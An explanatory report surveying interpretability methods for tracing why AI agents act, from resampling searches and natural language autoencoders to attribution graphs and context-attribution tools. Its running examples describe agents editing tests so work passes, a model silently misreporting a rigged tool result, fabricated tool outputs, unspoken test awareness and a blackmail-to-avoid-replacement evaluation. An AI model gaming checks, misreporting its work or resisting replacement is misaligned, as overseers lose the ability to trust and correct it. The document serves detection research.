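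The before-and-after effects of all the steps in a run add up to 100% minus the outcome's probability at the start. If an outcome starts at 20% and 40 steps contribute equally, each adds 2 points. Detecting an effect that small takes around 5,000 restarts on each side of the step. A more sensible approach is to measure the probability at the beginning and end of the stretch and report that the decision formed somewhere in between.

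### Searching a long run

Suppose a run has 640 steps and ended with the agent editing a test. Measuring the probability before every step with 50 restarts would take 32,000 continuations. A search that starts coarsely needs far fewer:

| Stage | Continuations |
|---|---|
| Measure the start and every 64th step after it (10 points, 30 restarts each) | 300 |
| Take the interval with the largest change and halve it six times, with 50 restarts at each midpoint | 300 |
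| Measure again before and after the step found, with 200 new restarts each | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 |

This search works well for large jumps. With a jump of 50 points, 50 restarts almost always show which half contains it. With a jump of 10 points, noise would lead to the wrong half about a quarter of the time at each halving. If the change is spread evenly over both halves, the decision was probably gradual and the search should stop. Two steps with opposite effects can also cancel out within an interval, so it helps to also measure at the candidate steps found by methods that use less compute.

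Even 1,000 continuations can take too much compute if each one has to finish the task. If the run is as long as the 13-million-token research project and the continuations average half that length, they would generate 6.5 billion tokens in total. The investigator can avoid generating most of these tokens by stopping each continuation once the relevant choice is clear, for instance when the agent edits either the test or the tax file.

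When a run has sub-agents, the analyst must also choose which agent's behaviour to vary. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, a 2026 survey, describes a method called C3 that keeps the history fixed, samples alternative messages from one agent, and compares how the whole group then performs.

The step this search finds may still contain dozens of sentences of reasoning, and Kroiz and colleagues could not tell which part of an influential action had made the difference. If the full reasoning is available, the investigator can repeat the search on the sentences within the step. For 64 sentences, this would take six more halvings with 50 restarts each, or 300 short continuations that each end at the next tool call. The developers of many closed models show only a summary of the reasoning, which outsiders can't resample. With an open model, or a developer's access to a closed one,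 the search can narrow a run of millions of tokens to one sentence whose activations are worth reading.

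## Reading chosen activations in plain language

Once a search has narrowed a long run to a few sentences, an investigator can examine what the model represented while writing them. A sparse autoencoder can describe an activation only with features from a fixed dictionary, and the labels on those features are often rough. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) generates a short text description of a single activation. In the invoicing run, the investigator might apply an NLA to activations from the tokens just before the agent named the test file, then check whether the descriptions mention an outdated total, a shortcut or a warning in the tax file.

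### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two models together to make the rebuilt activation resemble the original. They reason that the reconstructor can rebuild an activation well from a description only if the description carries much of the original's information.

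The researchers prompt the verbaliser to describe a vector, using a prompt that contains one placeholder token. A model normally begins by looking up a list of numbers for each token, but at the placeholder the researchers insert the activation instead, scaled to a suitable size. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages, choosing words partly at random, so two readings of the same activation will differ. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, receives only this description. A final linear step converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

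If h is the original activation, z is the description and AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate, training minimises the squared distance between the two activations:

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the mean activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean. If guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.50 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.70.

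Training has two stages, because an unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word. In the supervised stage, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This typically brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. The verbaliser starts out imitating another model's guesses, which were based on the text alone.

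Reinforcement learning then trains the verbaliser on new activations, making descriptions that lead to closer reconstructions more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the researchers add a penalty for drifting too far from the writing style of the supervised stage. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

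### The model that answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, a distressed user wrote that it was 3 a.m. and that they were drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room. The model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" does not seem to explain the switch, because the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne".

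The researchers examined five such transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the coming language well before the model wrote any of it, and they almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed fixated on the user's supposed native language, so the researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language. They then found such examples in the training data.

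That discovery is the strongest evidence in the case because it doesn't depend on the NLA being right. The descriptions suggested where to look. Without them, an investigator would have been unlikely to ask whether the model thought an English-speaking user was Russian.

### Asking a set question or reading off words

An investigator with a specific suspicion can instead use an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks one, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" The researchers compare the oracle's scores for the two possible answers, and ask again with the options reversed in case the order matters. This gives a number they can compare across many positions. Training an oracle also takes fairly little compute. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports 10 hours on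 one H100 processor for the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B.

The drawback is that the question can influence what kind of answer the oracle gives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simply rewording the question could shift their oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. When they asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but false explanation about memorable brand names. An NLA can also produce false explanations, but it isn't given a question that could influence them.

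The Jacobian lens (J-lens) produces single words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper, defines it for each layer as

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J · h))

The matrix J measures how a small change in an activation at a given layer affects the model's final layer, at the same position and all later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. W_U is the model's matrix for turning final activations into token scores. Applying J and then W_U to an activation gives a ranked list of the words it tends to make the model say, now or later. For example, Anthropic reports that when Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has mentioned, the list includes "ERROR".

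Once J is known, each reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer plus the final conversion into scores, so researchers can apply the lens to a whole agent run. But a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. The lens also has entries only for single tokens, so in a transcript about blackmail it displayed the fragments "black" and "ext". The template lens addresses some of these limitations. For each of about 12,700 common words, researchers average the model's activations at the end of short passages that the word would naturally continue, then adjust the average to emphasize what is distinctive about that word. This lens displayed "blackmail" directly. But users must choose its vocabulary in advance, and a few of the words rank highly on transcripts where they seem irrelevant.

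*The J++ Lens* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes a version of the Jacobian lens that discards groups of activations with noisy effects before averaging. In the paper's tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

The Russian transcript illustrates what single words can miss. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that an AI investigator using the J-lens at one layer found no specifically Russian words before "vodka". The investigator concluded that the model had no early representation of the user as Russian, which was wrong by the test's standard. The test used the NLA's findings as the correct answers, so the comparison was not neutral, but in this case the faulty training data support the NLA's account.

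### What a reading costs

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so applying it to every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about 5 million tokens of output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts longer than that. A million-token agent run would produce about 500 million. Applying the NLA only to a 20-token sentence at a decision point produces about 10,000 tokens, which a person could read in under an hour.

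Training takes far more compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, the reinforcement learning stage took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 processors each, or 576 processor-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. An investigator may not need to do this training, because the researchers have released trained NLAs for several open models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that an NLA loses little accuracy on lightly fine-tuned versions of the model it was trained on.

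Averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average can cover more of a run. With 256-token stretches, a million-token run needs about 3,900 descriptions, or about 2 million output tokens. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used Qwen3-8B to test how much information averaging loses.

One of their tests is close to an agent investigation. They gave the model clerical tasks it could not complete because a tool it needed was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some NLA descriptions of the invented passages mentioned "mock license records" or "fake wallet audit results". Such descriptions became more common when averaging over more tokens, but rarer once the averaged tokens extended beyond the invented passage. On transcripts without an invented result, the test gave false alarms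 about 1% of the time.

In another test, models had learned to keep a word secret. Descriptions revealed the word mostly at the very start of the model's turn, so any averaging of activations made it harder to find. Training the NLA on averaged activations as well as single ones reduced this problem. As with turn-averaged features, an investigator looking for a brief thought still has to check individual tokens.

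### Choosing which tokens to read

After a resampling search finds a sentence, the natural choice is to read the activations at every token of that sentence and at the last few tokens before the agent commits to a tool call. Reading each position more than once helps separate stable content from random variation in how the readings are worded.

To screen many runs, an investigator can read one token per turn. Anthropic applied an NLA to the start of every assistant turn in a collection of test transcripts, about 94,000 positions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that this flagged 198 positions (0.2%) where the model seemed to recognise a test without saying so. The paper also describes an experimental method that reads out whole phrases. At most tokens these phrases resembled upcoming text, but at full stops, line breaks and the closing tags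 of messages they often commented on the situation. If NLAs behave the same way, these are good places to read, but the paper did not test that.

Another option is to pick positions at random. The chance that n random readings include at least one from a thought occupying a share p of the tokens is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Random positions | Output tokens | Thought in 1% of tokens | Thought in 0.1% of tokens |
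|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25,000 | 39% | 5% |
| 300 | 150,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 1.5 million | almost 100% | 95% |

These figures are for an NLA that reports the thought whenever it reads a token that carries it. If it reports the thought only half the time, 50 readings find the 1% thought in about 22% of cases. Spacing the readings evenly helps if the thought is one unbroken stretch. Fifty evenly spaced positions would land on a stretch covering 1% of the tokens half the time, and 100 would always land on it.

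### Testing for unspoken awareness of a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used random positions to study evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognises it is being tested. For each transcript, they read the activations at 50 random tokens from Claude Opus 4.6's responses, leaving out tool calls. Another model judged whether each description referred to a test, and they marked the transcript as aware if at least one did.

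This measure marked 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding sessions (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations. It marked more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The measure rose when the researchers steered the model towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use lowered the measure or left it unchanged.

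The NLA did poorly on the blackmail evaluation, where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, much like the scenario Macar and colleagues studied. It marked fewer transcripts as aware than the number in which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test, so a text search would have done better. Each response ran to several thousand tokens and the written suspicion took up only a small part of it, so a sample of 50 random positions often missed it. Sampling was not the only problem, because even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. An investigator therefore can't treat the absence of a thought from NLA descriptions as evidence that the model didn't have it.

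Taking more readings also produces more false alarms if one hit is enough to flag a transcript. If one description in a thousand mentions a test by mistake, 50 readings per transcript will produce false alarms on about 5% of transcripts, and 500 readings on about 39%. Comparing a transcript's hit rate with the rate on similar transcripts is safer than relying on a single hit.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, question what the measure detects, because a model that merely represented a prompt as artificial, or as formatted like a benchmark, would respond the same way to the steering and the rewritten prompts. This objection is persuasive when it comes to belief. The experiments are good evidence that something in the model distinguishes tests from real use, but they don't establish that the model believes it is being tested.

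### Invented details and borrowed text

NLA descriptions often contain false statements, which is called confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured it by checking the descriptions' claims about the text the model had been reading. For a passage on Korean history, for example, the NLA correctly identified the theme but named a historical source the passage didn't mention. Across many passages, claims about the theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Most false claims were still related to the subject.

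When the researchers read activations at the last ten tokens of each text, claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true. Deleting a single true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, so a higher FVE doesn't mean that the details are more trustworthy.

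Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final stage of training in which a judge model rewarded accurate statements and penalised inaccurate ones. Using the judge throughout training mostly made the descriptions vague. For a notice about a Korean language event, the ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the version judged throughout training produced "academic event or presentation announcement". The judge could check only claims about the text and its likely continuation, so claims about the model's inner state, which investigators usually care about most, did not affect the reward.

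A description can also be accurate because it repeats what the model has just read. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text and no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read the activations at those 12 positions. A fairly high score therefore doesn't require any insight into what the model was doing. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises the same concern about earlier methods for describing activations. In its tests of extracting facts from activations, a model that saw only the input text did at least as well as those methods.

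There is some evidence that NLAs can reveal more than a model gets from reading the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. It did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself, with almost every wording of the question. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone. An investigator should therefore check whether a strong model would have reached the same conclusion from the transcript before crediting an NLA with a discovery about an agent run.

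### Why a description doesn't explain the action

Suppose that, just before the agent edits the test, the descriptions repeatedly mention both an outdated expected total and a possible error in the tax calculation. Even if the descriptions are accurate, the investigator can't tell from them which one led to the edit, or whether either did, because an activation can hold information that the model never uses for that choice. An NLA usually reads one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and can't show how information from different layers and positions combined to produce the action.

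Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether readings of this kind help predict a model's behaviour. They gave an AI predictor a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters to a and b. Predictors did no better with access to an NLA, an activation oracle or sparse autoencoder features than with the transcript alone. This held for both main target models and for predictors from three companies.

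The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions included an explicit causal link only 0.6% of the time. The predictors could not run their own experiments, so the result doesn't rule out using an NLA to choose experiments, as in the Russian case.

More training may not solve this. Bazzani and Mossing found that an NLA's ability to detect whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer stopped improving early in training. Its descriptions of how the model solved maths problems became less informative later in training, even while reconstruction kept improving. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) similarly reports that reconstructing activations more accurately does not necessarily reproduce the model's behaviour more accurately.

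An investigator can test a description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took NLA descriptions from the end of the formula, changed "rewarded" to "penalised", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between these activations to the model's activation at that token made odd answers much more common, while a random change of the same kind had less effect.

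In the invoicing run, the investigator could similarly change "the expected total is outdated" to "the expected total is correct" and see whether the agent repairs the tax calculation instead. If the agent's behaviour changed, that would be evidence that the edited content can influence its choice. It would not show how that influence reaches the token where the agent names a file, which the investigator could study with an attribution graph. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a graph to check what NLA descriptions had suggested about why the model misreported a tool's result.

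## Tracing the circuit behind one chosen step

### A tool result that the model ignored

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors noticed that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output when the output was wrong or surprising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a transcript in which a user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Its system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but also told it to report results accurately.

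NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later used that answer instead of the tool's. The descriptions mentioned deception and incorrectness only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. This conclusion is less secure than the rest because NLAs often miss thoughts the model had.

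The researchers then built an attribution graph for the answer. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active across the original problem, before any tool call. The model's answer drew on both this early result and the tool's result, and the "ends in 91" feature outweighed the "ends in 92" feature.

The NLA supplied a hypothesis without anyone having to guess it in advance, and the graph supported it by identifying the two competing sources and estimating which had more influence. Neither method explains why the early answer had more influence. A direct test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" feature in the original model and see whether it reports 492.

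This was an easy case because the transcript was short and the choice was a single number with one obvious alternative. The researchers knew both the right answer and the false one, so they knew which features to look for. Everything relevant was also still in the context when the model answered. In a long agent run, the investigator has to create similar conditions before a graph is useful.

### Which token to explain, and compared with what

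An attribution graph explains one token, but an agent's action contains many. A sensible target is the first token where the action and its alternative differ. In the invoicing run, that token is in the file path.

If the agent has already announced its choice in its reasoning, the investigator should trace a token in that announcement instead. To find a suitable token, they can replace a candidate, let the model continue, and check whether it edits the other file.

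The graph should also explain why the agent chose one file over the other. Since direct effects in the graph are linear, a feature's contribution to this difference is its contribution to one token minus its contribution to the other. Here is an invented example, measured in the scores that the model converts into probabilities:

| Feature | Towards the test file | Towards the tax file | Difference |
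|---|---|---|---|
| "A file needs editing" | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| "The expected total is outdated" | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| "Error in the tax calculation" | 0.5 | 1.8 | −1.3 |

Without the comparison, the general need to edit a file looks most important, although it barely affects which file the agent picks. If these were the only contributions, the total difference of 0.4 would favour the test file by about 3 to 2. When no alternative stands out, *ADAG* (2026), a system that automatically describes attribution graphs, traces from the five highest-scoring candidate tokens by default.

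### Circuits for sentences of reasoning

A sentence of reasoning can contain dozens of tokens, and tracing them all takes too much memory. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) automatically select a few tokens per sentence to trace. They aim to detect written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

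They first discard tokens about which the model had little uncertainty, as measured by entropy. They replace each remaining token with an alternative, regenerate the rest of the sentence, and measure how much the sentence's meaning and the model's later predictions change. This gives a necessity score, which they combine with the entropy:

importance = necessity × (1 + β × entropy)

Both quantities run from 0 to 1, and β is usually 0.5. The researchers keep the highest-scoring tokens and build one graph per sentence. Each graph starts from the last selected token and includes source features only at the selected positions.

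A small neural network then compresses each graph into a list of numbers. The method compares the relationships among these lists with those among the model's ordinary activations for the same sentences. It classifies the reasoning as unfaithful if the two patterns differ by more than a set threshold.

Shen and colleagues tested this on reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B, drawn from four datasets and labelled by people as faithful or unfaithful. The method was right 69% to 78% of the time, compared with 53% to 74% for a language model that judged the text against a rubric. Tracing every token took about twice as much memory and ran out on two of the datasets. Both selection steps helped. On logic questions, accuracy fell from 69% to 58% when the method used only entropy, and to 61% when it used only the replacement test.

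An investigator would probably find the token selection more useful than the classifier's final verdict. The classifier learns to predict labels that people assigned based on visible signs in the text, and its score doesn't identify which features were responsible. The classifier also transferred poorly between algebra problems and other subjects. Because each graph includes features only from selected positions within one sentence, it can't show the influence of an earlier tool result. To explain an agent's action, the investigator would have to add positions from elsewhere in the context.

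### Finding the parts of the context that matter

When an agent run is long, the investigator usually has to shorten the context before building a graph. They can use input attribution to decide what to keep. It scores pieces of the text by their influence on an output, without identifying internal features. *TracLLM*, for example, searches a long context for the sentences or passages that contributed most to a response.

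Tracing is harder for agents because their outputs are long and they wrote much of their context themselves. Scoring the influences on each output token separately can take hours. Older methods also give most of the credit to the model's reasoning, which comes between the input and the answer. In one example in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reasoning tokens received over 90% of the credit once the reasoning was long.

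Their method, FlashTrace, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, handles a whole span of output at once. It runs the model once over the complete text. In each attention head, the information that a source token j can pass on is a vector v_j, which is the same for every later token that reads it. FlashTrace can therefore add up the attention weights first:

contribution of j to the span = v_j × (sum of the attention that all tokens in the span pay to j)

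It computes each vector once, however long the span is. It then scores a contribution z by how much of the span's combined activation y would disappear without it:

score = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖)

Here ‖y‖ is the sum of the absolute values in y. If y = (4, 2) and z = (3, 0), the score is 6 − 3 = 3. If z = (−3, 0), which points the other way, the formula gives 6 − 9 = −3 and the score is set to zero. The scores therefore don't show which input worked against the output.

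FlashTrace normalises these scores and combines them across heads and layers. To pass credit back through the model's own text, it runs again with the reasoning as the target, giving more weight to the reasoning tokens that scored highly the first time. The final score of each input token is

w₀ + ρ₀w₁ + ρ₀ρ₁w₂ + …

where w₀, w₁ and so on are the token's scores in successive passes, and each ρ is the share of credit that stayed on the reasoning in that pass. For instance, suppose the first pass gives 10% of the credit to the input and 90% to the reasoning, and the second gives 40% to the input. The input's total is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46.

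FlashTrace took under 20 seconds on five A800 processors for a 100-token input and a 5,000-token output, while the fastest comparable method took more than 38 minutes. Storing all the attention weights would take memory that grows with the square of the text's length, but FlashTrace can recompute them as needed. In a test with 2,048 tokens, recomputing them cut memory use by 62% and took 42% longer.

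Pan and colleagues measured accuracy mostly on texts of 1,024 tokens. Their measure was the share of relevant input tokens that FlashTrace ranked in the top tenth. This share was 51% to 76% when the model had to follow a chain of variable assignments, and 38% on questions that required combining facts. When the model had to retrieve hidden facts, the share was 48% for two facts but only 7.5% for eight, perhaps partly because eight facts can fill more than a tenth of such a short text.

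Another test deletes the highest-ranked tokens first and measures how much of the output's probability remains on average, so lower scores are better. On questions that needed several steps of reasoning, FlashTrace scored 0.128 and the best older method scored 0.146. But FlashTrace scored 0.127 without the extra pass through the reasoning, so on these questions the improvement came from treating the output as one span. FlashTrace still outperformed older methods on a similar task at 4,096 tokens, but most agent runs are much longer.

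FlashTrace lists influential inputs but does not trace a circuit. Its scores measure how much information flowed from each input, not whether that input caused the output. Pan and colleagues suggest using it to locate the important parts of a long context and then tracing circuits there. They warn that it can miss evidence spread thinly over many tokens and score formatting too highly.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing negative scores. It replaces the input tokens under study with end-of-text markers, measures how the output's log-probability changes, and divides the whole change among those tokens. Tokens with positive scores support the output, and tokens with negative scores oppose it. On variable-tracking tasks, DeltaTrace found 88% of the relevant tokens on average, compared with 77% for FlashTrace, and used similar time and memory. FlashTrace did better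 in the deletion test when the model had to look up several separate facts.

DeltaTrace is also well suited to comparing actions. An investigator could score the edit to the test file and a matching edit to the tax file, then subtract the scores to see which passages pushed the model towards each edit. However, the baseline is a text full of end markers, which is unnatural, so the scores depend partly on that choice.

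### Checking the shortened context

The investigator can now build a shorter context from the high-scoring passages and whatever the agent needs to act, such as the task, the tool descriptions and the latest turns. Before tracing, they should check that the model still makes the same choice with similar probability. They can usually run the model on the full context for comparison, even when that context is too long for a graph. If the agent picks the test file 70% of the time with the full context but 95% of the time with the short one, the short context is missing something that favoured the tax file. The investigator can restore the deleted passages a few at a time until the probabilities agree.

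The same action can still have a different cause in the short context. To check for this, the investigator can make the same change to both contexts. If removing a comment from the tax file lowers the chance of a test edit by 30 percentage points in the full context, it should have a similar effect in the short one.

This check can miss duplicate causes. Suppose an old message and a recent summary both state that the expected total is outdated, and either would be enough to produce the edit. A short context that keeps only the summary passes the check, and the graph then attributes the edit entirely to the summary. Searching the full transcript for other places that make the same point takes little effort and would catch this.

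### Grouping the nodes

How finely to divide the graph depends on the question. The arithmetic case needed individual tokens because the dispute was over a final digit. For an agent's reasoning, sentences are usually more convenient. Pan and colleagues note that scoring by sentence takes as much computation as scoring by token and gives coarser but more stable results. Graphs with one node for each feature in each turn are better for a first overview of a longer stretch.

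Adding up scores within a group can hide opposing effects. If one half of a sentence contributes +3 to an edit and the other half contributes −3, the total is zero, the same as for an irrelevant sentence. The investigator should therefore keep separate totals for positive and negative scores. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* similarly records both the overall strength of a segment's influence and how consistent its direction is.

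### Causes that pass through text

In the arithmetic case, the model carried its early answer forward in its activations without writing it down. Those activations don't survive context compaction, because the model computes new ones from the summary that replaces the old text. An unwritten answer is therefore lost unless the model works it out again. Anything that happened before compaction can influence the agent afterward only through something written, such as the summary, a note or a saved file.

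A graph of the later action therefore ends at the words of the summary. To find out why the model wrote those words, the investigator needs another graph, built from the context the model had at the time.

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) shows what goes wrong when tracing stops too early. In one example, an airline's agent tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". Ordinary attribution gives the highest score to the preceding tool result, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. The paper's method scores all the earlier turns, selects up to three, and repeats the process for any that the agent wrote. When the method reaches a tool result, it moves to the tool call that produced that result, since the transcript already records the link. In this example, the method leads back to the agent's earlier decision that the customer was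 eligible, and from there to the customer's stated health reason and an insurance record.

On customer-service conversations averaging 27 turns, tracing back in this way raised the average share of original sources found from 18% to 87% with the two strongest scoring methods. The conversations came from GPT-4.1 and smaller open models did the scoring, so the method can work without access to the agent's internals. However, language models supplied the correct answers, and humans checked only a sample. Tang and colleagues point out that the results measure agreement with those annotations, not with the model's internal causes. The traces are best used to decide where to build graphs.

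Suppose that compaction happened during the invoicing run. The agent had read a comment in the tax file warning against changes, the summary said "avoid changing the tax code", and the agent later edited the test. A full account would have these links:

| Link | Explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The comment led to the sentence in the summary | Graph of that sentence, in the context before compaction | Delete the comment and generate the summary again many times |
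| The sentence reached the agent's later context | The recorded text, with no graph needed | Compare the saved summary with the agent's exact input |
| The sentence led to the test edit | Graph of the file path, in the context after compaction | Delete the sentence and restart the agent many times |

If a separate model wrote the summary, the first graph has to come from that model. A saved file also needs a check that nobody changed it after the agent wrote it and before the agent read it.

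### How errors add up along the chain

Because the connecting text is recorded, numerical errors in one graph don't carry over into the next. But a wrong graph can lead the investigator to the wrong sentence, making everything traced from there irrelevant. If each graph has a 90% chance of identifying the right cause and the mistakes are independent, a chain of five graphs is entirely right only 59% of the time. Testing each link before building the next graph catches many of these mistakes.

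The unexplained share of the influence also grows with each graph added to the chain. If features account for 60% of the influence in each of three graphs, they account for about 22% (0.6³) along the whole chain.

Real effects shrink too. Suppose the comment raises the chance that the summary contains the warning from 10% to 80%, and the warning raises the chance of a test edit from 20% to 70%. If the comment has no other route to the edit, its total effect is

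0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35

or 35 percentage points. With 50 restarts for each of the four probabilities, the 95% interval runs from about 21 to 49 points. An influence that passes through several more links may be too small to measure, even if every link is real.

If the environment allows it, the investigator can check the whole chain by deleting the original comment and running the agent all the way to the edit. If this lowers the chance of a test edit by about 35 percentage points, the links account for the effect. A drop of 60 points would mean that the comment also influenced the agent in some other way, perhaps because the agent reopened the tax file after compaction.

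## Using AI assistants to do the analysis

Each link in such a chain may need its own attribution graph, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) estimates that fully annotating one takes one to two researcher-hours. AI assistants can already do much of this work. Some label and group the nodes of a graph, some search the transcript for steps worth tracing, and some run a whole investigation, including choosing the experiments. The more of the work an assistant does, the harder it is for a person to check the result.

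### Labelling and grouping the nodes of a graph

A simple method is to have a language model sort features into groups based on their descriptions. Patel and colleagues did this for graphs of Google's small model Gemma-2-2B. An AI model first describes each feature, using five passages that activate it and the words the feature makes more or less likely. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and forms named groups. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, and finally merges equivalent groups and drops irrelevant ones. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and about 60 cents for one with 585 features.

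The researchers compared these groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a model read a group's description and had to pick which of ten features belonged to the group. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for human groups, 83.1% for automatic groups built from the 100 most influential features, and 22.1% for random groups. In another test, the model had to recognise passages that activated a group, and human and automatic groups scored almost the same (81.8% and 82.1%). The feature test favours the automatic method because that method formed its groups from the same kind of descriptions that the test used.

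Neither test shows whether a group did what its label suggests. To test this, Patel and colleagues used 100 questions like the one about Dallas, where the intermediate step is known. The method found a group for the right state or country in 97 of them. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

The method ignores where in the text a feature was active, which matters for agent runs. Features for the expected total might be active in the developer's message, the test output and the agent's later reasoning, and grouping them together would hide which occurrence influenced the edit. The labels were also too coarse for arithmetic questions. When Claude reported 491 instead of the tool's 492, a group called "numbers" would have hidden the competition between the two answers.

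*ADAG* groups neurons by their role in the graph instead of by their descriptions. For each neuron on each prompt, it computes how much every earlier token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each candidate next token. Researchers usually label a neuron from the text around the token where it is most active, which can miss the influence of distant tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers.

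If a is the similarity between two neurons' input lists and c is the similarity between their output lists, the two neurons' overall similarity on that prompt is

s = 2ac / (a + c)

with negative values of a and c set to zero. Two neurons that respond to the same words (a = 0.9) but have mostly unrelated effects (c = 0.1) score 0.18, whereas a plain average would give 0.5. The system averages s over the prompts where both neurons appear, then clusters the neurons. A person still has to choose the number of clusters.

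To label a cluster, one model drafts descriptions and another predicts the cluster's scores from each description alone. The system keeps the draft whose predictions correlate best with the true scores. On eight clusters that people had formed for the Dallas question, descriptions of what a cluster responds to had an average correlation of 0.774 when the model wrote them and 0.779 when an expert did. For descriptions of a cluster's effect on the output, the averages were 0.812 for the model and 0.648 for the expert. The comparison was biased towards the model, because the system used the same score to pick the best of 20 drafts.

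A more practical test used a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous medical advice. The user complains of "ridiculous" advice, has five pills left over, has forgotten which to take next and is in a hurry. In 14 of 50 responses (28%), the model gave harmful advice, such as taking all five pills at once. The researchers then switched off or doubled whole clusters.

| Label of the cluster | Harmful answers with the cluster off | Harmful answers with the cluster doubled |
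|---|---|---|
| "Pills safety redirect" | 88% | 20% |
| "Ridiculous-to-introductory" | 12% | 90% |
| "Medication safety deflection" | 0% | 38% |
| "Unsafe pill advice framing" | 56% | 38% |

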